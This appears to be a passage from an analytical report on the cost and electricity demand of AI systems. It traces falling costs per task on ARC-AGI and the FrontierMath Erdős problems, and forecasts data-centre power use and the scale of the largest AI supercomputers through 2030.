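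Deep Blue is a counterexample to the claim that the first superhuman system needs one of the largest computing budgets of its day. IBM had already built a machine of the same type with over 4,000 processors. According to Hsu, anyone willing to pay could have built a chess computer more than a hundred times as fast with the same chips. IBM invested mainly in design, and the first version of the chip alone took three years. That approach suits a game with fixed rules much better than a system meant to do nearly all intellectual work.

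### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, shows how fast the power needed to run a system can fall after a first success. The table is based on DeepMind's (2017) chart of each version's rated chip power. The chart gives no exact figures for the last two versions, so the table's figures for them are estimates based on AlphaGo Lee's power per TPU.

| Version | Achievement | Chips used to play | Rated power |
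|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion, 2015 | 176 GPUs | over 40,000 W |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, 2016 | 48 TPUs | about 10,000 W |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat the world's top players, 2017 | 4 TPUs | about 800 W |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat the earlier versions, 2017 | 4 TPUs | about 800 W |

Power fell about 50-fold in two years, while the program became much stronger. The real fall was probably larger. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* reports that AlphaGo also used 1,202 ordinary processors, which the chart seems to leave out, since its 40,000 watts come to a normal 230 watts for each GPU. (The article links this hardware to the match against Lee, but the figures come from a paper DeepMind published before it. By DeepMind's own chart, the version that beat Lee ran on 48 TPUs.)

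DeepMind credits the savings first to better hardware and later to better algorithms. Replacing GPUs with TPUs cut the power about fourfold between the first two versions. The number of TPUs then fell from 48 to 4, partly because AlphaGo Zero used its neural network to judge positions instead of playing out fast, random games. If the TPUs were equally fast, better algorithms account for a 12-fold reduction, three times the reduction from changing chips. This split is approximate because DeepMind also improved the program between the matches against Fan and Lee.

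According to Business Insider, DeepMind could run the first version of AlphaGo on a single computer with about a twenty-fifth as many processors, but it used the larger system to make the program play better. So part of the initial cost paid for playing strength that later versions got from better training.

Training still took far more power and hardware than running the finished program. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, an outside estimate, calculates that training used as much power as 12,760 human brains. At 20 watts each, that is 255 kilowatts, about 300 times the estimated power of the finished program's chips. For AlphaZero, a later program that also learned chess, DeepMind used more than 5,000 TPUs in training and four to play.

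### o3's changing price

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are easy for most people but were very hard for early language models. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, once paid people about $5 for each puzzle they solved, which provides a human price to compare with the models' costs.

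OpenAI's o3 was the first language model to do well on the ARC-AGI puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. The second result took 172 times as much computing and roughly halved the share of puzzles that o3 got wrong. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* (2025), o3 wrote about 43 million words for each puzzle, nearly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

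OpenAI had not set a price for the model, so ARC Prize assumed one. The software developer Simon Willison recorded an initial cost of $6,677 for 400 published puzzles, or $60 per million tokens. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, an older and very expensive OpenAI model. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* that this raised the estimate for the larger run from about $3,000 a puzzle to about $30,000. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

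The next table applies each price to the number of tokens that o3 used.

| Price assumed in | Per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 attempts | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The model did exactly the same work in every row. Articles that quote $3,000, $30,000 or $4,560 therefore disagree only about what OpenAI would have charged. (One entry in ARC Prize's own table still seems to use the March price. It gives $167 a puzzle for six attempts at the published puzzles, compared with $26 for the unpublished ones.)

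OpenAI never sold the version of o3 that it demonstrated in December 2024. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model and scored only 41% at its lowest setting, The Decoder reported. For a while, nobody could buy a model with the earlier version's ability.

### From $4,560 to 52 cents

By early 2026, other models had matched or beaten o3's scores at a small fraction of its cost.

| Model | Reported | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
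|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | by March 2026 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | by March 2026 | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | by March 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

The cost of the highest score fell almost 9,000-fold in about 15 months, from $4,560 to $0.52, and the newer score is 10 points higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs about a tenth of what ARC Prize paid people to do the same work.

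That ratio exaggerates the pace, because o3's last 12 points were so expensive. o3's cheaper run gives a fairer comparison. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum comment, lists Gemini 3 Pro at almost the same score for 49 cents, a 53-fold fall in eleven months. This figure also depends on the price assumed for o3. It would be 40-fold with the first estimate and 400-fold with the March one.

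Cheaper chips explain very little of this fall in cost. Computing per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year, which leaves a factor of about 35 to 40 to be explained by other causes. These could include better algorithms, smaller models, more training on puzzles of this kind and lower profit margins. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the version of o3 that was tested on 75% of the published training puzzles, and later developers had another year to prepare for the same test. Some of the fall may therefore be specific to ARC-AGI-1.

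*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, calculates that GPT-5.2 Pro cost 1/390 as much as o3's larger run. It says this probably reflects fewer parallel attempts rather than an algorithmic breakthrough. The saving did come from making fewer attempts, but developers had to build a better model first. With fewer attempts, o3's score dropped to 75.7%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% without making a thousand attempts, so it must be better at each one.

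Prices also fell for much lower scores. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 21% at about five cents a puzzle, while o1-pro had cost roughly $11 for a similar result. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports 57.5% at 25 cents with a freely downloadable model, compared with 53.6% at about $29 for a system from 2024, but notes that the two systems took the test under different rules.

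The cheapest of these results comes from a small model built for such puzzles. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports a score of 29.5% at $0.0007 a puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 34.2% at a cost that ARC Prize lists as $0.04 a puzzle, 57 times as much. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% with no change in its ability, which reduced the ratio to 11. The comparison favours the small model, because its cost covers only rented chips, while Luna's price also has to cover OpenAI's other expenses.

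Few of these scores are strictly comparable. The small model's result comes from the 400 published puzzles, while o3's headline scores come from unpublished ones. The survey found eight systems with scores on both sets, and all of them scored 5 to 38 percentage points lower on the unpublished puzzles. A difference that large can be greater than a year's improvement in scores, though it would hardly change a 50-fold fall in cost.

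### Harder puzzles, higher bills

ARC Prize has since made two harder tests, and costs went back up each time. On ARC-AGI-2, the system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) scored 72.9% on unpublished puzzles at $38.99 each. Retries probably added to that cost, since 84% of the system's requests to GPT-5.2 failed in its run on published puzzles. GPT-5.2 Pro on its own scored 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored 77.1% at 96 cents, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, so this price also fell, by a factor of at least 16.

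ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. Early attempts were expensive and scored poorly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on 55 unpublished games, in a test that cost over $10,000.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% for $26,098 with ARC Prize's standard software. With software that used OpenAI's own memory features, it scored 99.9% for $18,817. Over the same 55 games, that would be about $475 and $342 a game. People who took the test earned about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. Astra therefore cost at least 19 times as much per game as a person.

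For anyone deciding whether to use Astra or hire a person, the person's fee is the better comparison, because Astra's bill covers far more than electricity. ARC Prize suggests comparing the AI's cost with the cost of the energy a person's brain uses, which would be 0.067 cents a game.

Astra, however, cost less when it reasoned more. With the standard software, it cost $49,791 with no separate reasoning and $26,098 at its highest reasoning setting, where it also scored far better. Presumably it wasted fewer moves when it had worked out how to play. Long reasoning can lower the total cost of a task if it prevents mistakes.

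### What a new proof costs

The tests above have known answers, but *FrontierMath Erdős*, from Epoch AI, measures what it costs to discover something new. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and whose solutions would each merit a paper in a leading journal. The AI has to write its proof, or disproof, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

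In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Four models solved none. The fifth, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000, based on $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate.

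The true spending was higher, because Adamczewski and Bloom didn't know Astra's price when they ran the test and used an older model's price instead. Astra turned out to be about twice as expensive, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 went on to $545 or more. Their total of roughly $20,000 seems to assume that each attempt stopped on time. The run must have cost about $36,000, and it produced a third solution that they don't count because it cost $405. With that solution included, the run cost an average of about $12,000 per solution.

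They made more attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, which brought the number of solved problems to five. The table covers all attempts, and its costs come from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
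| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or $44,000 per problem solved. The successful ones cost only about $4,600, or 2% of the total. Astra solved two problems on every attempt, at an average of $159 per attempt for one and $211 for the other. Nearly all the money went on problems it couldn't solve, because nobody knew beforehand which ones those were.

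A developer that reports only its successes can therefore make discovery look very cheap. OpenAI said in August that ten new results from Astra had cost roughly $2,000 in total, at an older model's prices. That is about $200 each, close to what Astra's cheaper successes cost in Epoch AI's tests. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success and hasn't disclosed how many or what those attempts cost. If failures took up the same share of spending as in Epoch AI's tests, the total cost, including failures, would be about 50 times as high, though OpenAI may have chosen its problems better.

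Writing the proof in Lean adds to the cost. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI. Astra may have failed on some problems because its budget was too small to write out a correct idea in full.

There is no defensible estimate of what the same results would cost from human mathematicians. If a mathematician's time costs $100 an hour (an assumption for illustration), $10,000 buys 100 hours and $44,000 buys 11 weeks of full-time work. Few people would expect to settle a famous problem in that time. Problem 1 dates from 1931, and nobody has counted the hours mathematicians spent failing to solve it. The AI cost figures also leave out the time experts must spend studying each computer-checked proof before it is of much use to anyone else.

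Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Without knowing what those proofs cost, including failed attempts, we can't tell whether the number solved rose from 5 to 17 because discovery became cheaper or because OpenAI spent more.

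### How prices fall while bills rise

For a language model, the cost of a task is

cost per attempt = price per token × tokens per attempt

cost per solved task = cost per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

When a model attempts each puzzle many times, as o3 did in its larger run, the cost per puzzle is the total for all attempts. At $80 per million tokens, 1,024 attempts of about 55,700 tokens each cost $4,560.

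The price per token can therefore be a poor guide to the price of a result. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model whose price Epoch AI borrowed, but Astra was the cheaper model for this work. In the official run, Sol had a budget of $20,400 for the 68 problems and solved none of them.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that a fixed level of benchmark performance became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while benchmark runs on the leading models cost 3 to 18 times more. Both can happen because buyers of the newest models want better results, which may require more tokens, more attempts or a larger model.

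In an invented example, the cost of any given ability falls to one-seventh each year, while each year's hardest task would take 35 times as much computing as the previous year's if efficiency stayed the same.

| Year | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | – | – |
| 1 | $14 | $500 | – |
| 2 | $2 | $71 | $2,500 |

A customer who always wants the hardest task done each year pays five times as much as the year before (35 / 7), while one who only needs task A soon pays almost nothing. The ARC tests seem to follow a similar pattern. The cost of scoring 75% on the first test fell from $26 to 49 cents, and Astra's games on the third test later cost at least $300 each.

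The best model doesn't always cost the most to run. *Gemini Takes the Lead* compares what it cost to run several models on one collection of benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and cost $892, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower and cost $2,486. GLM-5, a freely downloadable model, cost $547 and finished one point behind GPT-5.2, which cost $2,304. Companies that don't need the best result can often save most of the money immediately.

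High running costs therefore seem to last a year or two for a fixed task, at least when developers can train for it. o3's best result cost about 900 times what a person charged, but within 15 months a better result cost a tenth of what a person charged. The cost of running a broadly superhuman system might fall in a similar way. Its early price would then determine who could use it first and how long they had it to themselves. Costs could stay high for longer in research, where customers keep asking new questions and most of the money goes to failed attempts.

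## Electricity demand of data centres

Between 2010 and 2018, the world's data centres increased their computing several-fold while using almost the same amount of electricity. Their electricity use then roughly doubled by 2024 and rose another 17% in 2025, to 485 TWh. Hardware is still becoming more efficient, but demand for computing, mainly for AI, is now growing much faster than efficiency. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, expects data centres to use about twice as much electricity by 2030. Other forecasters expect much more, though some earlier forecasts were far too high.

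### How data centres kept their electricity use flat

The main study of this plateau is *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), by Eric Masanet and colleagues. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020), by co-author Koomey, lists the changes they found.

| Quantity | Change from 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Compute instances | 6.5 times as many |
| Physical servers | 1.3 times as many |
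| Data storage capacity | 26 times as much |
| Electricity per computation on a server | a quarter as much |
| Electricity per terabyte stored | about a tenth as much |
| PUE (facility power ÷ IT power) | 25% lower |
| Total electricity | from 194 to 205 TWh, 6% more |

A compute instance is a virtual machine, software that behaves like a separate computer. One physical server can run many at once. Before virtual machines became common, a company often gave each program its own server, which drew power even though it sat idle most of the time. In *How much energy do data centers really use*, Masanet and Lei (2020) attribute the plateau in electricity use to the spread of virtual machines, better servers and storage drives, and a move from small server rooms to large cloud sites with efficient cooling.

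A rough calculation shows how these changes kept total electricity use flat. If the average server drew the same power in 2018 as in 2010, 30% more servers and a 25% lower PUE would have multiplied electricity use by 1.3 × 0.75 ≈ 0.98. Each server did far more work for that power because its processor was more efficient and it ran five times as many virtual machines.

Compute instances grew by a factor of 1.26 a year, and the number of instances per unit of electricity grew by a factor of 1.25. The energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers has since improved faster, by a factor of 1.34 a year, although the comparison is loose because a compute instance isn't a fixed amount of computing. But Epoch AI found that the raw computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, power has to grow by a factor of 1.9 a year even if efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4.

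Some of the earlier gains can't happen again. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American sites with AI equipment had an average PUE of 1.145 in 2024 and expects it to fall only to 1.136 by 2030.

Running servers closer to capacity could still save some electricity. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030, servers running AI models will do only 20% of the work they could, because owners need enough servers for the busiest hours. An idle AI server draws about 20% of its rated power. If a fully loaded one draws all of it, raising the average workload from 20% to 80% would cut the electricity used per unit of work by about 40%. Owners can make this saving only once, and it is smaller than a single year's growth in AI capacity.

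Koomey and his co-authors thought existing technology could absorb one more doubling of computing demand after 2018, which would have taken three years at the growth rate of the 2010s. Masanet and Lei warned in 2020 that AI could make demand grow faster than efficiency later in the decade.

### Current totals

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives data centres' electricity use as 485 TWh in 2025, which implies about 415 TWh in 2024. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. The website Tech Jack Solutions gives the IEA's 2030 figure for these AI-focused centres as about 465 TWh, which implies about 155 TWh in 2025.

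| Electricity use, TWh | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, all data centres (IEA) | 415 | 485 | 950 |
| World, AI-focused data centres (IEA, partly derived) | 103 | 155 | 465 |
| US, all data centres (Smith and colleagues) | 192 | 234 | 649 |

The IEA's forecast of global data centre electricity demand has barely changed in a year. In April 2025, the agency projected that data centres would use 945 TWh in 2030, slightly more than Japan's total electricity use, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025).

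The American and world forecasts in the table are not very consistent. If American data centres used 649 TWh of a world total of 950 TWh, those in the rest of the world would use about 300 TWh, compared with 250 TWh now. The IEA's own forecast for the United States was about 430 TWh. Replacing it with Smith and colleagues' 649 TWh would raise the world total to about 1,170 TWh.

Smith and colleagues may overstate the American share, though, because they use worldwide data on the chips that companies such as Google design for themselves and assume that all of these chips go to the United States.

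### Why gigawatts and terawatt-hours differ

Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres worldwide had a power capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. It adds up the power of all the AI chips the largest makers have sold, then multiplies the total by 2.5 to account for the rest of each site. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives "over 10 gigawatts" from the same sales data. The lower figure seems to cover only the chips, since 30 GW divided by 2.5 is 12 GW.

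Converting capacity into yearly electricity use requires a load factor, the average power draw as a share of capacity:

electricity in a year = capacity × load factor × 8,760 hours

At full load all year, 30 GW of capacity would use 263 TWh. Epoch AI finds that AI data centres typically average 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. At 70%, it would use 184 TWh.

That is still too high for 2025, because global capacity reached 30 GW only at the end of the year. If it grew steadily from 15 GW over the year, it averaged about 22 GW. At a load factor of 70%, these sites would have used about 130 TWh, not far below the 155 TWh that the IEA's figures imply. The two organisations' estimates therefore roughly agree.

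They agree less about growth. An annual doubling of capacity should eventually double electricity use each year, but the IEA's figure for AI-focused sites rose by only half. Part of the difference could come from chips that buyers had received but not yet switched on. The IEA also found from satellite images that the capacity of the most advanced AI sites more than tripled in 18 months, which is roughly equivalent to doubling in a year. Its wider category of AI-focused data centres probably includes older sites that grow more slowly.

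The forecast of 649 TWh for the United States shows how many different gigawatt figures can describe the same electricity use:

- The average power draw over the year would be 74 GW.
- At a load factor of 70%, the sites would need a capacity of 106 GW.
- Smith and colleagues estimate that owners use only about 50% of the grid connections they ask for, so those connections would total 148 GW.

Electricity use can also grow without any new capacity. In one scenario, Smith and colleagues assume that servers running AI models are busier and draw more power when idle, so the same machines use 782 TWh instead of 649 TWh.

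### Training, experiments and running models

Training accounted for about 35% of the power that American AI servers drew in 2024, according to Smith and colleagues. They expect this share to fall to about 20% by 2030 as more people and companies use the finished models. These shares come from a market research firm, because AI companies publish little about how they divide their computing.

Ostrovsky reports that final training runs use less than a quarter of the research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the 35% of AI server power used for training in 2024 also includes experiments and failed attempts, final runs used less than 9% of AI server power that year.

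The true share may be much smaller. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025) cites an IEA estimate that training all large AI models since 2020 had used about 0.1% of one year's data-centre electricity. That would be about 0.4 TWh, slightly more than the 0.31 TWh Epoch AI later estimated for Grok 4 alone.

Ordinary chatbot use also accounts for little of the total. Ostrovsky reports that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours (Wh) to reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy for developing the model. A microwave oven uses more in ten seconds. If a billion people each sent ten such messages a day, the replies would use about 2.2 TWh a year, or 1.4% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

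AI agents use much more energy because they run the model many times for each request. A programming agent may read dozens of files, plan a change, write code, run a test, read the error message and try again. At each step, the model has to process everything it has read so far as well as the new text. The IEA estimates that reasoning, agent tasks and video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. A task that used 1,000 times as much as the chatbot message would take 0.6 kilowatt-hours, enough to run the microwave for almost three hours at the rate above.

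The gap between growth in supercomputer performance and growth in energy efficiency helps explain why electricity use rises even as each simple task takes less energy. S&P Global (2026) reports Google's claim that a text prompt to its Gemini models took 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. After a tenfold fall, a 50% rise in electricity use would have powered 15 times as many of the same tasks. The number of users only tripled, so each would have had to run five times as many tasks on average. It seems likelier that many users moved on to tasks that use more energy, though some of the extra electricity also went into training.

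### Do forecasters leave out AI workers?

Some people object that forecasters extrapolate from the growth of today's data centres and so overlook the possibility that AI systems will do much of the world's work. Running hundreds of millions of AI workers could take far more electricity than training them.

Forecasts based on chip counts include the electricity used both to train and to run AI models. Smith and colleagues assign about 80% of AI server power in 2030 to running models. AI workers will need more electricity than forecast by 2030 only if companies buy more chips than forecasters expect or use them more heavily.

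The forecast electricity could support a large workforce of model copies. In the earlier example of a model with 10^12 active parameters, an H100 ran between 3 and 20 copies, each writing 10 tokens a second. Including cooling and other equipment, each copy needs between 78 and 520 watts. Smith and colleagues expect American AI servers to use about 360 TWh in 2030. If cooling is added and 80% of the total goes to running models, they would have an average of 37 GW, enough for 70 to 470 million copies. If the servers are idle as often as Smith and colleagues assume, the number falls to between 40 and 260 million, though chips better than the H100 would raise it.

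But one copy may not do the work of one person. If an AI system has to process 10 million tokens to do what a person does in a day, each AI worker would need the computing of about 12 copies, because a copy writes only 864,000 tokens in 24 hours. The same electricity would then support only 3 to 22 million workers. That estimate may be too low, since many of an agent's tokens are text it has already read, which takes less computing to process.

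The objection is right about how uncertain the number is, and it matters more for the years after 2030. Electricity for a copy that needs 520 watts costs about five cents an hour at ordinary prices, which would hardly discourage an employer. The supply of chips and power is a more likely limit. The IEA says that shortages make very high demand less likely before 2030, but that demand could exceed its projections after that.

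### Forecasts for 2030

Forecasters use several methods and often measure different things. The table converts gigawatts to TWh using a load factor of 70%, except where forecasters give TWh.

| Method | What it covers | Forecast for 2030 | Electricity, TWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the growth in AI power (Ostrovsky) | US, AI only | possibly 100 GW | 610 |
| Extending the growth in chip supply (RAND) | World, AI only | up to 327 GW | 2,000 |
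| Counting chip and server shipments (Smith and colleagues) | US, all data centres | – | 649 (521–843) |
| Similar method (IEA) | World, all data centres | – | 950 |
| Energy-economy model | US, AI only | – | 420 |

The highest figure comes from RAND, an American research institute, and appears in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). It is more than four times the IEA's figure for AI-focused data centres. Even RAND's forecast assumes that growth will slow. If the 30 GW of late 2025 doubled every year, AI data centres would reach 960 GW by the end of 2030, about 80% of American generating capacity in 2022.

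Extrapolations also depend on their starting point. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports an earlier study involving Epoch AI, which put American AI capacity at about 5 GW and expected it to exceed 50 GW by 2030. Epoch AI's possible 100 GW is twice as high. The 5 GW figure looks low beside Epoch AI's later count of 30 GW worldwide, a large share of it in the United States.

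Counting shipments avoids some of this uncertainty. Smith and colleagues estimate how many servers buyers have received and will receive, remove each AI server from the count after five years, and multiply the number in use by their average power and the site's PUE. Their forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, which falls to 590 TWh if AI servers last only four years, or to 578 TWh if buyers receive 15% fewer AI chips.

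The shipment forecast is the largest weakness, because chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead. Analysts recently cut their estimates of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised their revenue forecasts. They now expect fewer but larger chips that each draw more power, so electricity demand will not necessarily fall in proportion to shipments.

The average power draw of each server is also uncertain. Smith and colleagues' assumptions imply that AI servers in 2030 will draw at most 46% of their rated power on average, well below Epoch AI's figure of 60–80% of site capacity. Rated power and site capacity aren't quite the same, but if servers averaged 60% of their rated power, the American total would rise to about 780 TWh.

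*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), an anonymous paper under review for a conference, adds AI to a model of the whole economy and energy system. In this model, demand for computing rises with income and falls as the price of computing rises.

In the main scenario, a 1% rise in income raises demand for computing by 2.5%, and American AI data centres use about 420 TWh of electricity in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050. Changing how strongly demand responds to price alters electricity use by no more than 5%. If a 1% rise in income instead raises demand by 3.5%, electricity use around mid-century is about 150% higher.

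The 420 TWh estimate is close to what Smith and colleagues' forecast implies for AI, but this agreement is weak evidence. Their main scenario holds energy per operation constant, which contradicts the historical record. If computing performance in the model instead doubles every 2.34 years, close to the measured improvement in energy efficiency, electricity use falls to levels they call implausibly low. The likely reason is that income growth can't produce growth in AI computing close to the recent rate. If incomes rise 2% a year, demand in the model rises only about 5%. The model may suit the decades after the boom better than the years before 2030.

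### Connection requests and earlier mistakes

Utilities also base forecasts on developers' requests for grid connections. S&P Global reports that Dominion Energy, which serves the large cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, has 70 GW of requests waiting, three times as much as in early 2025. If developers built all of these sites and the sites drew half of their requested power on average, they would use about 310 TWh a year. All American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024.

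Adding up such requests exaggerates demand, because a developer who needs one site can ask several utilities for power and choose the best terms. Each utility counts the request and may keep it on its list even after the developer builds elsewhere. Developers also request more power than they need at first, since they fill sites with servers gradually, and some never raise the money to build. The IEA found that only about a fifth of American projects to power data centres with on-site gas plants had begun clearing land or building.

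If developers build half of the 70 GW requested from Dominion (an assumption for illustration) and use half of each connection, demand would average 17.5 GW, a quarter of the total requested, although the utility would still have to plan for peaks. Lovins reports that Texas's grid operator had 99 GW of requests from large new users in February 2025, including 41 GW from data centres. Its record demand at the time was 85.5 GW.

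Lovins, who has studied energy efficiency for decades, compares this rush with one in 1999. That year, the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020, and many officials believed it. Investors lost money on hundreds of power plants that nobody needed. In 2024, data centres used 4.7% of American electricity. That figure leaves out home and office computers, but they can't account for the difference between 4.7% and half.

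Forecasters made a similar mistake in the 2010s by scaling up old estimates of electricity use in line with internet traffic or investment. Data centres' electricity use rose only 6% from 2010 to 2018, but some forecasters concluded that it had doubled. Traffic grew 11-fold over the same period, and if electricity use had grown as fast, data centres would have used over 2,000 TWh in 2018. Masanet and Lei found that a popular claim about the emissions from watching Netflix implied that Netflix's data centres used 370 TWh a year, 1.8 times as much as all the world's data centres actually used.

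Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres used 22% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and they expect a rise of 29% in 2026. Their method counts machines and the power each one draws, so unlike the earlier extrapolations, it includes improvements in efficiency. Their forecast of 464 TWh for 2028 is more reliable than their forecast of 649 TWh for 2030, because chip orders extend no more than two years ahead. These estimates count against Lovins's argument in May 2025 that AI had hardly begun to affect American electricity demand, though his warning about speculative requests still holds.

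## How long spending and power can keep growing

Sites already under construction should keep the largest AI supercomputers growing at about the recent rate until 2028. If that trend continued to 2030, the largest single machine would cost at least $200 billion and need as much power as nine nuclear reactors supply. Power shortages will probably delay such machines or force owners to spread them over several sites, but are unlikely to prevent them. In the long run, money looks like a firmer limit than power, because the companies that buy most of the hardware now invest more cash than their businesses generate.

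### Growth on a fixed budget

If the cost of the largest machine stops rising, its performance can grow only as fast as cost-efficiency, and if its power stops rising, only as fast as energy efficiency.

| What stops growing | Yearly growth in performance | Gain in five years | Years to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 98-fold | 5 |
| Spending, with cost-efficiency at the chip trend | 1.49 | 7-fold | 12 |
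| Spending, with cost-efficiency at the whole-machine trend | 1.3 | 4-fold | 18 |
| Power | 1.34 | 4-fold | 16 |

The chip trend leaves out servers and networks and includes some gains from 4-bit numbers, so a real machine might improve less than 7-fold. Once an owner reaches the limits of both spending and power, performance can grow only as fast as cost-efficiency or energy efficiency, whichever grows more slowly.

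Developers could still do more training on a machine of fixed size by running it for longer, but they have already used much of this option. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if training runs keep lengthening 1.4-fold a year, the largest will last 16 months by 2030, which is longer than one estimate of the best duration. Beyond some point, a developer would finish sooner by waiting for better chips and starting later.

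### The projection for 2030

Pilz and colleagues project their trends forward from Colossus in March 2025 to June 2030. The next table compares their projection with sites that are built or under construction.

| June of | H100-equivalents | Power | Hardware cost | Largest sites, built or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 500,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion | Prometheus: 760,000 (May 2026) |
| 2027 | 1 million | 1 GW | $25 billion | Colossus 2: 1.5 million (November 2026) |
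| 2028 | 3 million | 2 GW | $50 billion | Hyperion: 3.7 million (January 2028); Fairwater, Wisconsin: 2.3 GW (spring 2028) |
| 2029 | 8 million | 5 GW | $100 billion | – |
| 2030 | 20 million | 9 GW | $200 billion | – |

The figure for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's dashboard, updated on 5 November, and is higher than the 1.1 million in Epoch AI's other recent data. With either figure, the largest site is ahead of the projection. It is less certain that Hyperion will be ahead, because the projection measures performance at 16-bit precision and Epoch AI uses 8-bit. If Meta filled Hyperion with Rubin chips, its 3.7 million H100-equivalents would be about 1.7 million at 16-bit precision, well below the 3 million projected for that June.

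The last two rows have no sites to compare, but this is weak evidence against the projection because Epoch AI finds that owners can build a gigawatt site in about two years. Construction for a June 2030 machine might not start until 2028, although a site nine times as large would probably take longer. One candidate is a 1.8 GW site in Wyoming, which its developer says is designed to grow to 10 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. OpenAI's Stargate project should exceed 9 GW by 2029, but Epoch AI counts seven American sites in that total.

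In a separate Epoch AI forecast, the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW, a wide range with 9 GW near the middle. The forecast starts from training compute and then allows for more efficient chips and longer runs.

Chip factories could probably make enough chips for such a machine. It would need about 2 million, which Pilz and colleagues estimate at between 1% and 27% of the world's production in 2030, depending on how fast factories expand. Each chip would be much larger than today's. Including its share of the servers and network, it would cost about $100,000 and draw 4.5 kilowatts, compared with $35,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip at Colossus.

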